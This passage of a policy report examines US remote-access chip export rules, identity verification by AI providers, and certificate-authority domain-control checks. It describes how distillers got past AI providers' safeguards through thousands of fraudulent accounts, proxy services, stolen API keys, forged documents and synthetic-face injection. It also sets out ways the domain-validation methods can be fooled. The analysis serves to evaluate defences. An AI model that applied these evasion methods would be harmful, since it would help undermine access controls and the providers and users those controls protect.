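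The Commerce Department could also use export controls, which its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers and which usually cover goods crossing borders. In 2009 BIS advised that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, because the customer receives no hardware or software, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concludes that data centres could therefore rent computing power to customers in countries that could not have received the chips.

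In 2023, BIS tightened its rules on the chips themselves by requiring a licence to send advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the chips were going to a third country. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) dates this requirement to 17 November 2023. BIS confirmed in guidance on 31 May 2026 that it still applied, after a partial retreat from other rules had left companies unsure.

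Those other rules were part of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing system for chips that would also have restricted some cloud services for Chinese AI developers. In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. Mondaq's *Throwing Away The Toaster* (2025) warned that this decision would reopen a gap in the controls on rented computing.

Two developments in January 2026 pointed towards restricting remote access to chips again. *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* (Li, 2026) reported that the House of Representatives had passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS explicit power over remote use of chips. BIS also set conditions for exporting certain chips to China. One, published in the US government's official journal (Federal Register, 2026), is that the recipient must use "rigorous" KYC procedures to keep unauthorised parties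 from using the chips remotely. A company in China would therefore have to check customers to help enforce US export controls.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The Act had not become law when BIS issued its own rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, which took effect when it was published on 19 November 2026. PolicyRisk's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges* (2026) lists the rule as Federal Register document 2026-23529. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from getting around existing chip restrictions by renting from data centres in third countries.

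The main provision, section 744.24 of the export regulations, requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if the sender has "knowledge" that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million aggregate TPP of computing power to certain foreign companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in a group of arms-embargoed countries that includes China, Russia and Iran. BIS decides on licences case by case.

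#### Working out the threshold

Total processing performance (TPP) rates a chip's speed. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), TPP is twice the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers involved. The rate is doubled because each operation combines a multiplication and an addition. Including the doubling, an H100 performs about 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16, or about 15,832. Aggregate TPP is the sum over all the chips in a group.

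Dividing 12 million by the rating of each chip gives the number a data centre can offer before it crosses the line:

| Nvidia hardware | TPP per unit | Most units within the limit | Units that exceed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,832 | 757 (11,984,824) | 758 (12,000,656) |
| B200 | 36,000 | 333 (11,988,000) | 334 (12,024,000) |
| B300 | 54,000 | 222 (11,988,000) | 223 (12,042,000) |
| Rack of 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 4 (10,368,000) | 5 (12,960,000) |

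If Northmere had a Chinese parent, its five hundred chips would total 7.9 million if they were H100s, which is under the limit, and 18 million if they were B200s, which is well over it. The Shanghai start-up INF Tech used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia. At the B200's rating, those chips total about 83 million, almost seven times the limit.

The limit applies to the total that a data centre provides to all companies of this kind, so the operator cannot assess Northmere alone. If Northmere takes 500 H100s and an unrelated Chinese-owned customer takes another 258, the two together exceed the threshold. An operator cannot avoid the limit by spreading the chips over several buildings, because the rule counts "linked data centers" together. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes these as facilities networked to share resources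 and workloads as a single whole. However, a company that rents 700 H100s from each of two unconnected operators appears to stay under the limit at both.

This threshold is low compared with those in earlier proposals. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer receive 26.9 million TPP of chips a year without a licence. The 2023 executive order counted operations and set its threshold at 10<sup>26</sup>. Based on an estimate by Heim and colleagues, 758 H100s would need almost twenty years to reach that number. BIS counts capacity, so its threshold applies whether the customer uses the chips to train a model or to run one. This closes the gap Egan and Heim had left for running finished models, but it also brings in companies far from the frontier of AI development. Systems used only to recommend products, services or content, such as those of online shops, are exempt if the exporter reports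 the arrangement to BIS.

#### Knowing the customer's customers

A chip seller does not normally know who rents time at the data centres it supplies. Under the new rule it has to ask. Suppose a server manufacturer wants to sell H100s to an operator in Norway, where Northmere is a customer:

1. The manufacturer asks the operator for information about its KYC checks, including whether anyone in Macau or the listed countries directly or indirectly owns or controls its customers.
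2. If the answers show that the operator will stay within the threshold, the manufacturer can ship without a licence under this section. It must warn the operator that a later change of use would need authorisation.
3. If the answers show more than 12 million TPP going to such companies, the manufacturer needs a licence.
4. If the operator refuses to answer or cannot, the law presumes that the manufacturer knows of a prohibited use, unless the manufacturer resolves the doubt before shipping.

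The fourth step makes the rule much stronger because it counts a seller's ignorance against them, whereas elsewhere sellers can often protect themselves by not asking awkward questions. Even without the presumption, "knowledge" in export law includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller cannot ignore strong hints.

Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) cites BIS's explanation that the control also covers customers from outside the listed countries if they train models for, or supply models to, a company in those countries. Northmere could therefore be entirely British-owned and still be covered because of a contract with a firm in Shenzhen. Checking Northmere's ownership would not reveal that contract, so the operator would have to ask what Northmere is doing and for whom, and mostly rely on its answers.

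The ownership test is also ambiguous. The licence requirement depends on a company's headquarters and ultimate parent, but the accompanying due diligence note refers to ownership or control. Holland & Knight think BIS is reading "ultimate parent" broadly enough to include control. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes the requirement itself as covering companies that individuals in those countries own or control. Anthropic's rule for its own customers, by contrast, sets a threshold of more than 50% ownership. Under a control test, a Chinese investor with 30% of Northmere and the power to appoint its directors might be enough to trigger the licence requirement.

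The duty continues after the chips arrive. If the Norwegian operator later takes on Chinese-owned customers and crosses the threshold, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer that needs a licence. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the requirement applies to whoever possesses the hardware, even an operator that had no part in importing it. Operators that already served such customers above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence.

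National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that BIS expects sellers to keep records of what they learn about a data centre's checks. The rule names the facts that those checks should establish, but it appears to leave the choice of evidence largely to the data centre. A customer could give a nominee's name as its owner, and the operator and manufacturer could both record it with their paperwork in order. The presumption of knowledge deals with data centres that will not answer, so it does not address customers that lie. The rule's text also does not show whether companies comply, and by early December 2026 the rule had been in force for barely two weeks.

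#### Data centres inside the United States

The text of section 744.24 does not cover chips in American data centres. The section restricts exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, and its note on customer checks refers to the "foreign data center". As National Law Review points out, a chip installed in the United States has not been exported. If Northmere were Chinese-owned, the section would not apply to its renting a thousand B200s in Virginia, but renting the same chips in Norway would require a licence. American cloud companies' data centres abroad are not exempt.

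The 2024 proposal would have partly filled this gap, because it applied to US providers and their foreign customers. With it stalled, data centres outside the United States have the stricter legal duty to learn who is renting. This may make some sense, because American authorities can inspect a data centre in Virginia and order its owner to cut off a customer, which was Egan and Heim's argument for preferring rentals to exports. But someone still has to know that the customer is Chinese-owned, and this rule does not require the operator in Virginia to find out.

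#### Disputes over the rule's authority

The rule's legal basis is open to challenge. BIS had advised for years that renting out computing power was not an export, and it had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers. WilmerHale find it unclear whether BIS has authority to impose every part of the rule without that Act. Others could argue that the licence requirement applies to chips, which BIS undoubtedly regulates, and that export controls ordinarily restrict how exported products are used. That argument seems stronger for new shipments than for an operator in Norway that bought its chips years ago and has now signed a new customer.

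BIS also maintains that some past rentals were already unlawful. The 2023 rule covered chips exported "for an entity" with headquarters in China, and BIS now interprets this to include data centres where such a company uses more than half of the computing power. It has told companies to report themselves if they broke the rule. Yet in October 2023, when it issued the rule, BIS said it was still considering how to respond to Chinese use of rented computing. This weakens its claims about past deployments, which Morrison Foerster call "contestable". If the interpretation stands, operators may have to establish who used most of their computing power in earlier years from sign-up records that they did not collect for this purpose.

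### Nationality and the order of June 2026

The June 2026 order that led Anthropic to take Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 offline for 18 days was based on each user's nationality, whereas chip controls depend mostly on where companies are based.

The information that providers normally hold would not have helped much in determining citizenship. A French student in Boston connects from an American network and may have an American address, bank card and university email account. An American working in Berlin looks German by the same measures. Even the ID checks described earlier would leave gaps, because both companies accept driving licences, which American states issue to foreign residents. Anthropic would have needed a passport or similar proof of citizenship from every user, and many Americans do not have a passport.

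For a business account, Anthropic would have seen only requests carrying Northmere's API key, so Northmere would have had to sort its own employees by citizenship. In practice, Anthropic could have asked Northmere for a promise, but Northmere could easily have given a false one.

A strict passport check would still have been fairly easy to get around. A foreign national could borrow an American colleague's login or ask the colleague to type in the question. To prevent borrowed logins, Anthropic would have had to match a face at each login, not just at sign-up. It could hardly have prevented a colleague from typing in someone else's question.

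The episode is good evidence that a leading AI company could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, but weaker evidence about what a company could do with six months to prepare. Anthropic could have demanded passports from everyone and accepted losing customers, but the government withdrew the order before the company had to try.

### Identity and record-keeping laws elsewhere

Other countries have gone further than the United States in requiring identification from ordinary customers. In April 2022, India's national cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, directed data centres and cloud, virtual-server and VPN companies to record each customer's validated name, address and contact numbers, the period of hire, the network addresses assigned, the purpose of the service and the customer's "ownership pattern". They must keep these records for at least five years after the customer leaves.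 The directions set no compute threshold, so providers must record the same details for someone who rents one small server for a month as for an AI developer.

The Indian list covers several facts that a cloud company might want to know about Northmere, including its owners and its plans, though the company has only the customer's word for the plans. The directions are mainly useful after an incident, when investigators want to trace a network address to a name. They can't do that if the customer gave a false name.

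China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, requires companies to obtain real identity information from people who sign up for internet access, phone service, domain registration, online publishing or instant messaging, and to refuse service to anyone who won't provide it. A registrar that follows the law therefore has an identity on file for a domain's holder, whereas elsewhere control of a new domain usually shows nothing about the holder's identity. A foreign AI company running a domain check would not see the identity on file, although the Chinese authorities could ask for it.

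In June 2022, the VPN company ExpressVPN removed its servers from India because it did not want to keep the records that India's directions required. It continued to offer its customers Indian network addresses from machines in Singapore and Britain.

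## How identity checks fail and what they cost users

An identity record is of little use if the identity is false, and people who want access to AI models have given false identities in bulk. Much of the public evidence comes from three accounts that Anthropic published in 2026. They concern distillation, which means training one model to imitate another's answers. Developers routinely distil their own models, but Anthropic objects when competitors covertly distil Claude. Anthropic does not sell to Chinese companies, so a Chinese developer that wants Claude's answers has to pose as someone else or go through a reseller.

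### Fraudulent accounts in bulk

According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax collected over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. They used proxy services, which open accounts in large numbers and resell access. One service ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the developers' requests with those of unrelated customers. Whenever Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it. Anthropic tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups because fraudsters exploited those most often.

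Seven months later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described campaigns by seven Chinese companies and gave totals for five of them:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges observed | Fraudulent accounts mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Nearly 5,000 in the first of two pools |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380, in one ten-day period |
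| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | No figure |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273, in one ten-day period |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | More than 1,500 |

Some of these accounts would have been hard to spot individually. Moonshot sent almost 300,000 requests through its 5,380 accounts in the ten-day period, or fewer than six per account per day, which an honest developer could easily send. Zhipu used its accounts much more heavily. Anthropic counted 770,609 exchanges in one part of Zhipu's operation over ten days, or about 280 per account per day if they all went through the 273 accounts.

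The proxy services used false identities, stolen API keys, and fake or stolen payment cards. Alibaba's first pool of accounts relied on disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards, and residential proxies, which relay traffic through home internet connections. When Anthropic banned that pool, Alibaba quickly moved to the second. Some of its accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so a single account could serve three companies.

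Anthropic does not describe anyone beating its passport and selfie check in these campaigns. Many of the accounts may never have faced one, because Anthropic asks for ID only in certain circumstances, such as when it sees signs of resale or use from an unsupported country. It bans accounts that fail the check but gives no figure for how many fraudulent accounts pass. The campaigns therefore provide little evidence about how well the document check works, though they are strong evidence that ordinary sign-up checks fail.

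Anthropic is accusing its competitors here, and outsiders cannot inspect most of its evidence. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did not respond to CNBC, according to Adevărul's *Mii de conturi false, folosite pentru accesarea modelelor Anthropic*. *Anthropic 揭 7 大 Claude 濫用類別 由網絡攻擊到導彈研發* (unwire.hk, 2026) reports that three US security agencies made similar accusations against six Chinese companies, and that a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman called the accusations groundless. OpenAI has also told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions, according to the law and policy site Just Security.

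### Stolen keys and resold access

A provider can identify its customer correctly and still serve a criminal who has stolen that customer's API key. Anthropic describes hackers, suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters, who stole a company's AI API keys from its software suppliers. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. One of the hackers had also downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched their code for passwords and keys that developers had left inside.

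Checking the key's owner again would not have helped, because the owner was genuine. Replacing keys every seven days, as Anthropic requires of some customers in its security programme, would have cut the three weeks to at most one. Even a week is a long time for these attackers, who in another intrusion went from one stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud environment in roughly three hours.

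Resale also separates the customer from the user. Moonshot secretly forwarded some requests for its own model, Kimi, to Claude and presented the answers as Kimi's. One of those users, who Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance data about a single person and asked whether that person was behaving abnormally. To check this user's identity, Anthropic would have had to reach someone who did not know they were using Claude.

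According to Anthropic, MiniMax set up a proxy service through a shell company with no obvious links to its parent, and the service offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Business verification could confirm that such a company exists and that its director may act for it, but the provider would still not know it was dealing with MiniMax. Checks at sign-up also cannot stop customers from selling a model's answers afterwards. SenseTime, another Chinese developer, got some of its data without an account by buying transcripts of conversations with Claude from data vendors, who had obtained them from intermediaries that logged their users' exchanges.

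### Forged documents and faces

Phone checks are among the cheapest to defeat. Many online services text a code to a new user's phone, and dealers sell temporary access to numbers that can receive one. University of Cambridge researchers who tracked this market for the year to July 2025 found average prices of about $0.26 for an American number, $0.10 for a British one and nearly $5 for a Japanese one. At the American price, 20,000 numbers would cost about $5,200.

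Forged documents can also be cheap. In 2024 a website called OnlyFake sold images of fake identity documents for $15 each, and a journalist used one to pass the identity check at OKX, a cryptocurrency exchange. One success is not enough to estimate how often such forgeries pass, and Persona's checks could be better or worse than OKX's.

An impostor may not need to forge much to pass a company check, because answers copied from official records would match when a provider compares them with those records. A Russian-speaking espionage group that used Claude broke into a North African government technology agency and took more than 300,000 national identity records, along with registry data on over half a million companies. Anthropic does not report that anyone used this data to open accounts.

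Impostors fake selfies in two main ways. In a presentation attack, the impostor puts an object such as a printed photo, mask or screen in front of the camera. In an injection attack, the impostor bypasses the camera and feeds the verification software a prepared or synthetic video. Asking applicants to turn their heads will expose a printed photo, but is much less effective against software that puts a synthetic face on a live person and follows their movements.

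The US government's digital identity guidelines, which Temoshok and colleagues revised in 2025, address both attacks. Remote services must look for signs of a presentation attack, try to confirm that images come from a genuine camera, and check submitted media for manipulation. At assurance level 2, a forger who applies from their own phone can tamper with the phone as well as the picture. The supervised, on-site check at level 3 makes injection much harder.

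The guidelines also grade documents as fair, strong or superior, and reserve the top grade for those with digitally signed data, such as a modern passport with a chip. A service that reads the chip can check the signature with the issuing government's public key. A forger can make a convincing passport page for $15 but cannot sign the data without the government's private key. OpenAI and Anthropic refuse digital IDs, although a mobile driving licence can carry this kind of signature. A signature doesn't stop a thief from using a stolen passport, so the service still needs to compare the user's face with the passport photo.

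### Honest applicants who fail

Stricter checks also reject more honest people. Suppose 100,000 people apply for an account, of whom 1,000 are impostors. A check that catches 90% of impostors and wrongly rejects 2% of honest applicants would turn away 900 impostors and 1,980 honest people, so more than two-thirds of the rejected applicants would be honest. These rates are invented, and OpenAI and Anthropic do not give real ones in their instructions to applicants.

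Some people fail before the face check because they lack an accepted document. OpenAI accepts IDs only from supported countries, and Anthropic refuses temporary paper documents, which may be all someone has while waiting for a replacement licence. The US guidelines provide for "trusted referees", trained staff who can help applicants unable to meet the normal requirements. Under the guidelines, services should also have a way to handle complaints. An honest applicant with an unusual document may benefit more from having a person review the case than from a slightly better algorithm.

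Monitoring customers' behaviour also burdens honest users. CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial* reports that some developers had to update their software because of Anthropic's defences against distillation, and that its filters can block legitimate requests in less than 0.1% of cases. At that rate, a customer who sends a million legitimate requests could have up to 1,000 blocked. Since 24 September 2026, Anthropic has also charged for blocked requests in areas where the error rate is below 0.1%, so some honest customers may pay for requests it blocked by mistake.

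### Leaks of stored IDs

A stolen photo of a passport can be useful to a thief for years after the owner closes the account it was used to verify. Techdirt's *Another Day, Another Age Verification Data Breach* (2025) reports that in October 2025 the chat platform Discord disclosed a breach at an outside customer-service company that exposed users' government IDs. These users had appealed decisions about their age. The Rage, a publication about financial surveillance, reports that the thieves stole 70,000 ID photos and demanded a ransom.

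Letting a person review doubtful cases on appeal is fairer to applicants, but someone then has to store their identity documents and let staff open them. Leaving the images with a vendor, as Anthropic does with Persona, doesn't remove the risk of a leak, since Discord users' IDs leaked through a vendor.

#### What the Persona exposure revealed

In February 2026, security researchers found some of Persona's code openly accessible on the internet. They described 2,456 source files and 53 megabytes of source maps, which make a website's compressed browser code readable to programmers, according to PC Gamer's *Discord's experimental UK age verification provider looks to have sprung a leak*. The researchers counted 269 verification checks in the files. The software could compare a selfie with photographs on watchlists, search for unfavourable news coverage of a person, and report suspicious activity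 to the US Treasury's financial crime unit.

The software could do these things, but it did not necessarily do them to any particular user. Persona told the security company Malwarebytes that no customer uses all 269 checks, that the exposed system was a test environment isolated from the live service, and that no personal data was exposed (Malwarebytes, *Age verification vendor Persona left frontend exposed, researchers say*, 2026). In its own account, Persona (2026) says the code held no customer data, passwords or keys.

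The researchers had stressed that the code was on what they called a government endpoint, and Fortune (2026) also described the endpoint as government-authorised. Persona replied that it was still seeking the authorisation that cloud companies need to serve US federal agencies, and that the domain had never had federal customers. By Persona's timeline, an engineer created the test site on 4 February, the researchers published their post on the afternoon of 16 February, and Persona took the site down about three hours later, 24 minutes after its security team heard of the post.

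One of the researchers, who goes by vmfunc, then corresponded with Persona's chief executive and eventually agreed that some of the concerns were not severe, according to HotHardware's *Discord Concludes Persona Age Check Pilot As UK Privacy Concerns Erupt*. But vmfunc told the chief executive "there is no way I can fully trust you". The researchers found no references to the US immigration enforcement agency, despite speculation online.

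The incident was therefore much less serious for users than the Discord breach. It may have helped forgers a little, because the trade site Biometric Update reports that the researchers could see how the software formatted requests and validated answers. Users also learned that the software could check much more than an age or a name. The claim that no personal data leaked comes from Persona itself, but the published accounts of the researchers' findings describe code and no customer records.

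Discord tested Persona in Britain in January and decided not to continue. It now requires companies that estimate users' ages from their faces to do so entirely on the user's phone, a condition Persona did not meet, according to Biometric Update's *Discord apologizes for Persona snafu, delays global age verification rollout*. Keeping face scans on the phone leaves no central store of them to steal. But an AI company that checked identity this way would have to trust a result from a device the applicant controls, and injection attacks exploit that trust.

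### Is behaviour a better signal than identity?

Given these burdens on users, providers could ask for fewer passports and monitor what accounts do more closely. Anthropic's experience lends this a good deal of support. It found the February campaigns through signs such as synchronised timing, shared payment methods and thousands of variations on the same prompt. Its head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, also mentioned sudden waves of new accounts. These signs can appear even when the name on the account is real, so they could also reveal a stolen key.

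Early evidence in Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) suggests that new defences had cut distillers' data collection by around 90% to 99% by October. The improvement came largely from blocking attempts to extract Claude's reasoning, the working it writes before its answer, which is especially useful for training a competitor. Anthropic also banned tens of thousands of accounts. It could block a request without knowing who sent it.

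Customers' behaviour is less useful for detecting misuse when a few requests can do the damage. A company that wants to copy Claude needs millions of answers, which gives Anthropic many requests to analyse. An impostor who obtained GPT-6 Cyber in Northmere's name might need only one successful attack, and the requests could look just like those of an honest security tester, so OpenAI has good reason to ask who the applicant is before it grants access.

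Monitoring users' behaviour may not protect their privacy any better than checking their identity documents, because users who never showed a passport may still be identifiable. Anthropic traced some accounts to specific DeepSeek researchers from information attached to their requests, and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. PC Gamer's *Anthropic is loudly complaining about other companies using Claude* relays one reader's worry that the company can apparently identify its users easily.

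The best argument for identity checks is that they make bans expensive. For someone who harvests answers in bulk, what matters is roughly:

cost per answer = cost of opening an account ÷ answers obtained before the ban

If each account required a real person's face and passport, and people lent theirs for $50, identities would add about 89 cents to the cost of each answer at Moonshot's 56 requests per account. At Zhipu's rate of about 2,800 exchanges per account over the ten days, they would add less than 2 cents. Identity checks raise the cost of an account, and good monitoring reduces the number of answers each account yields, so each makes the other more effective.

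The price of $50 per identity is a guess, and it would not stop everyone. At that price, 20,000 identities would cost $1 million, which a large AI company could afford. The company would also have to recruit 20,000 people, any of whom might reveal the scheme. This assumes that the provider enforces a limit like OpenAI's of one verified account per person. With such a limit, identity checks seem a considerable deterrent to a proxy service but a weak one to a government that can issue its own passports.

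Monitoring how accounts behave looks like the better first defence against bulk copying, with ID checks for suspicious accounts. For a few dangerous capabilities, checking identity first seems worth the trouble it causes honest users.

### Proving one fact without revealing the rest

Some of the privacy cost is avoidable, because a provider often needs one fact and collects a whole passport to get it. In June 2026 Anthropic needed to know whether users were American, which does not require their names, birth dates or photographs. A digital credential with selective disclosure lets people prove one fact and keep the others to themselves. A common design works like this:

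1. A passport office lists facts about the holder, such as name, birth date and nationality, and attaches a different random number to each.
2. It runs each fact and its number through a hash function, which produces a short fingerprint that nobody can practically reverse: fingerprint = H(random number, fact).
3. It signs the list of fingerprints and gives the holder the signed list, the facts and the random numbers.
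4. To prove nationality, the holder shows the provider the signed list, the nationality and the random number that goes with it.
5. The provider recomputes that one fingerprint, finds it in the list and checks the passport office's signature.

The random numbers prevent a provider from guessing a user's nationality. Without them, the provider could compute the fingerprint of every nationality, since there are only about 200, and see which was in the list.

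This design still lets companies track people. The signed list looks the same every time, so OpenAI and Anthropic could compare the lists they received and discover that they had the same customer. The passport office can prevent this by issuing many single-use credentials. Another solution is a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical way to prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The holder can then prove "I have a valid credential that gives my nationality as American" without showing the signed list.

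Complete anonymity would make bans useless, because a banned customer could return with a fresh proof. To prevent this, the credential can contain a secret number, which the holder's software combines with the provider's name to produce a pseudonym. The same person always gets the same pseudonym at OpenAI but a different one at Anthropic, and a zero-knowledge proof shows that the holder computed it correctly. OpenAI could then ban a person without learning their name, provided that the issuer gives each person only one secret number.

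People can still lend their credentials. Someone who will hand over a passport and pose for a selfie will probably also unlock a phone, and a provider that sees no face may be even less likely to notice. A credential also contains only what its issuer knows. A passport office can vouch for nationality, but it does not know whether Northmere's employee is authorized to order five hundred chips for the company, and no issuer can vouch for what the employee will do with them. People without a suitable credential would still need another way to verify themselves, and laws like India's, which require providers to record names and addresses, make it hard for providers to accept anonymous customers.

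### Fraud that nobody detects

All the account figures above cover only fraud that Anthropic found. The totals for five companies in its September report add up to about 190 million exchanges, nearly 12 times the February figure. Copying may have grown that much, or Anthropic may have become better at detecting it. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025, but this total covers every kind of violation. A large number of bans could also mean either that detection is good or that opening another account is easy.

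The 90% to 99% fall in extraction has a similar weakness. Anthropic can measure only the extraction it recognises, so it could not distinguish an attempt that evaded its defences completely from no attempt. CNN Chile reports that extraction was too small to measure on some days, and that Anthropic had not yet seen a very sophisticated and persistent attempt to evade the new defences.

To estimate how many impostors get through, a provider could hire testers to apply with forged documents, other people's faces and shell companies, then count how many of these applications its ordinary staff and software approve. The test would cover only the tricks the testers thought of, but it would give a pass rate for those tricks, which a count of banned accounts cannot provide.

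## How a domain-control check works and what it assumes

Software can finish a domain check in seconds, without storing passport photos or needing staff to review them. The procedures that certificate authorities (CAs) follow are public, so anyone can study them to work out how a check could be fooled, but not how often that happens.

### The file-based check

Barnes (2019), in *Automatic Certificate Management Environment (ACME)*, sets out a standard way for a website's software to get a certificate without human help. According to Let's Encrypt's *Challenge Types*, a guide from a non-profit CA that uses ACME, the file-based check is the most common type. Suppose Northmere wants a certificate for northmere.example:

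1. Northmere's software creates an account key pair and registers the public key with the CA. It signs all its later requests with the private key.
2. It orders a certificate for northmere.example.
3. The CA replies with a random token, such as k3Vd9QmZ1xT7sLw0RbYc2A.
4. The software joins the token to a fingerprint of the account's public key and puts the result in a file on Northmere's web server.
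5. It tells the CA that the file is ready.
6. The CA looks up northmere.example in DNS, connects to the address it finds and asks for the file over plain, unencrypted HTTP.
7. The CA compares the file with the text it expects. If they match, it accepts that this account controls the name.
8. The software sends the public key that will go into the certificate, which must differ from the account key, and the CA signs the certificate.

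In step 6, the CA requests this address:

`http://northmere.example/.well-known/acme-challenge/k3Vd9QmZ1xT7sLw0RbYc2A`

It expects the file to contain the token, a dot and the fingerprint, which is shortened here:

`k3Vd9QmZ1xT7sLw0RbYc2A.pW8eJ5...Zt4c`

To pass, Northmere only has to control one path on the web server its domain name points to, not the domain's DNS records or the rest of the website.

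The token must have at least 128 bits of randomness, but it is not secret. The CA gives it to whoever placed the order and includes the token in the URL it requests. The randomness makes each challenge new, so a file left over from an earlier check cannot be used to pass a later one.

Anyone can request a certificate for any domain, because the CA does not know who controls a domain until it runs the check. An attacker can therefore choose when the check happens, for instance on a night when nobody at Northmere is watching the network.

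### Tying the answer to an account

The fingerprint protects Northmere from someone who sits between it and the CA. A CA might, for example, pay an outside company to relay traffic to its servers. If the file contained only the token, a dishonest relay could steal Northmere's authorisation:

1. The relay blocks Northmere's order and sends an identical one from its own account.
2. It passes the CA's token on to Northmere, which publishes the file as usual.
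3. The CA finds the right token at northmere.example and credits the relay's account.

With the fingerprint included, Northmere's file identifies Northmere's account, but the CA expects the relay's, so the check fails. This part of the file does not need to be secret, although Cloudflare describes it as something only the applicant and the CA know. An eavesdropper who copies the file gains nothing, because the text works only for Northmere's account and the eavesdropper lacks that account's private key.

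The fingerprint does not stop an attacker who can receive and answer the CA's request. Such an attacker opens an account, orders a certificate for northmere.example and returns a file with the attacker's own fingerprint, which is what the CA expects. Barnes acknowledges this limit.

The account key is also worth stealing because it lets a thief obtain certificates using checks that Northmere has already passed, without touching Northmere's web server.

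### Why the CA uses plain HTTP

The check uses plain HTTP, even though this gives the CA no proof of who is answering, because that proof normally comes from a certificate on the web, and Northmere may not have one yet. For the same reason, if a website redirects the request to an encrypted HTTPS address, Let's Encrypt accepts a certificate there that has expired or that the site signed itself.

A CA could require a valid certificate at renewal, when the site should already have one. But an owner who had lost the key or let the certificate expire would need an exception, and an attacker could ask for the same exception.

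Barnes gives a different reason for requiring HTTP. Customers often share a web server, which may send HTTPS requests to a default site that belongs to one of them. That customer could then pass the check for someone else's domain.

The CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements*, the rules on which CAs and browser makers agree, also let CAs use a similar file check that does allow HTTPS. In this check, the CA must not include the whole token in its request, presumably because some servers repeat the requested address in their error pages. ACME's request does include the token, but a server that only repeated it would still fail because its response would lack the fingerprint.

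### The DNS and email checks

For ACME's DNS check, Northmere's software joins the token and fingerprint as before, runs them through a hash function and publishes the result in a TXT record. With a made-up, shortened hash, the record looks like this:

`_acme-challenge.northmere.example.  TXT  "Vb3kR7...9sQ"`

The CA computes the same hash, looks up the record and compares the two. Northmere has to control at least this one record in its DNS zone, which is the set of records for its domain. It doesn't need a web server.

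Control of the DNS zone suggests more authority than control of a web path, and the rules let CAs issue certificates for more names based on it. After a file check on northmere.example, a CA can issue certificates only for that exact name. After a DNS check, it can also issue them for payroll.northmere.example and any other name ending in northmere.example. It can also issue a wildcard certificate that covers many such names at once.

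This may be more than the person who published the record intended. Sahib, Huque and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Control Validation using DNS*, point out that ACME's record looks the same whether the applicant wants a certificate for one name or a wildcard. Automation adds another risk, because if Northmere stores its DNS zone password on its web server so that the software can publish these records, anyone who breaks into the server can also control the whole zone.

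The email check is simpler. The CA sends a random value to one or more of five addresses at northmere.example (admin, administrator, webmaster, hostmaster or postmaster), and someone must return it within 30 days, for example by following a link. The applicant needs access to only one of these mailboxes, so a temp who looks after the webmaster's inbox for a week could pass.

CAs are abandoning this check. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC-090* (2025) argued that someone who can read a mailbox does not necessarily control the domain's DNS or website. Email also depends on more systems than a web request does, often including an outside mail company and separate DNS records. An attacker may also be able to force the mail servers to drop their encryption. All 27 CAs and three browser makers that voted supported the change, and CAs may not rely on email checks at all from 15 March 2028. According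 to Google (2025), this and two related ballots require CAs to give up 11 older methods, including checks by phone and physical mail.

CAs used to also check control of a domain by emailing the contact address listed in WHOIS, a public directory of domain holders. Researchers at the security company watchTowr exposed a weakness in this method by registering an expired domain that had once hosted an official WHOIS server. More than 135,000 systems kept sending queries to it, according to *SSL.com to Deprecate Domain Contact-Based Email Domain Control Validation*. Whoever ran that server could have supplied false contact addresses and received the CA's emails.

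### Four assumptions

All three checks rest on the same four assumptions, though what each assumption requires depends on the method.

| Assumption | File check | DNS check | Email check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The name leads to the right address | DNS gives the address of Northmere's web server | The CA finds Northmere's real name servers | DNS gives the address of Northmere's mail server |
| Traffic reaches the right machine | The CA's request arrives at that web server | The CA's query arrives at those name servers | The CA's message arrives at that mail server |
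| Only the owner has access to the tested place | Nobody else can write to the path | Nobody else can edit the zone | Nobody else can read the mailbox |
| The result still holds when someone relies on it | Northmere still has the domain | Northmere still has the domain | Northmere still has the domain |

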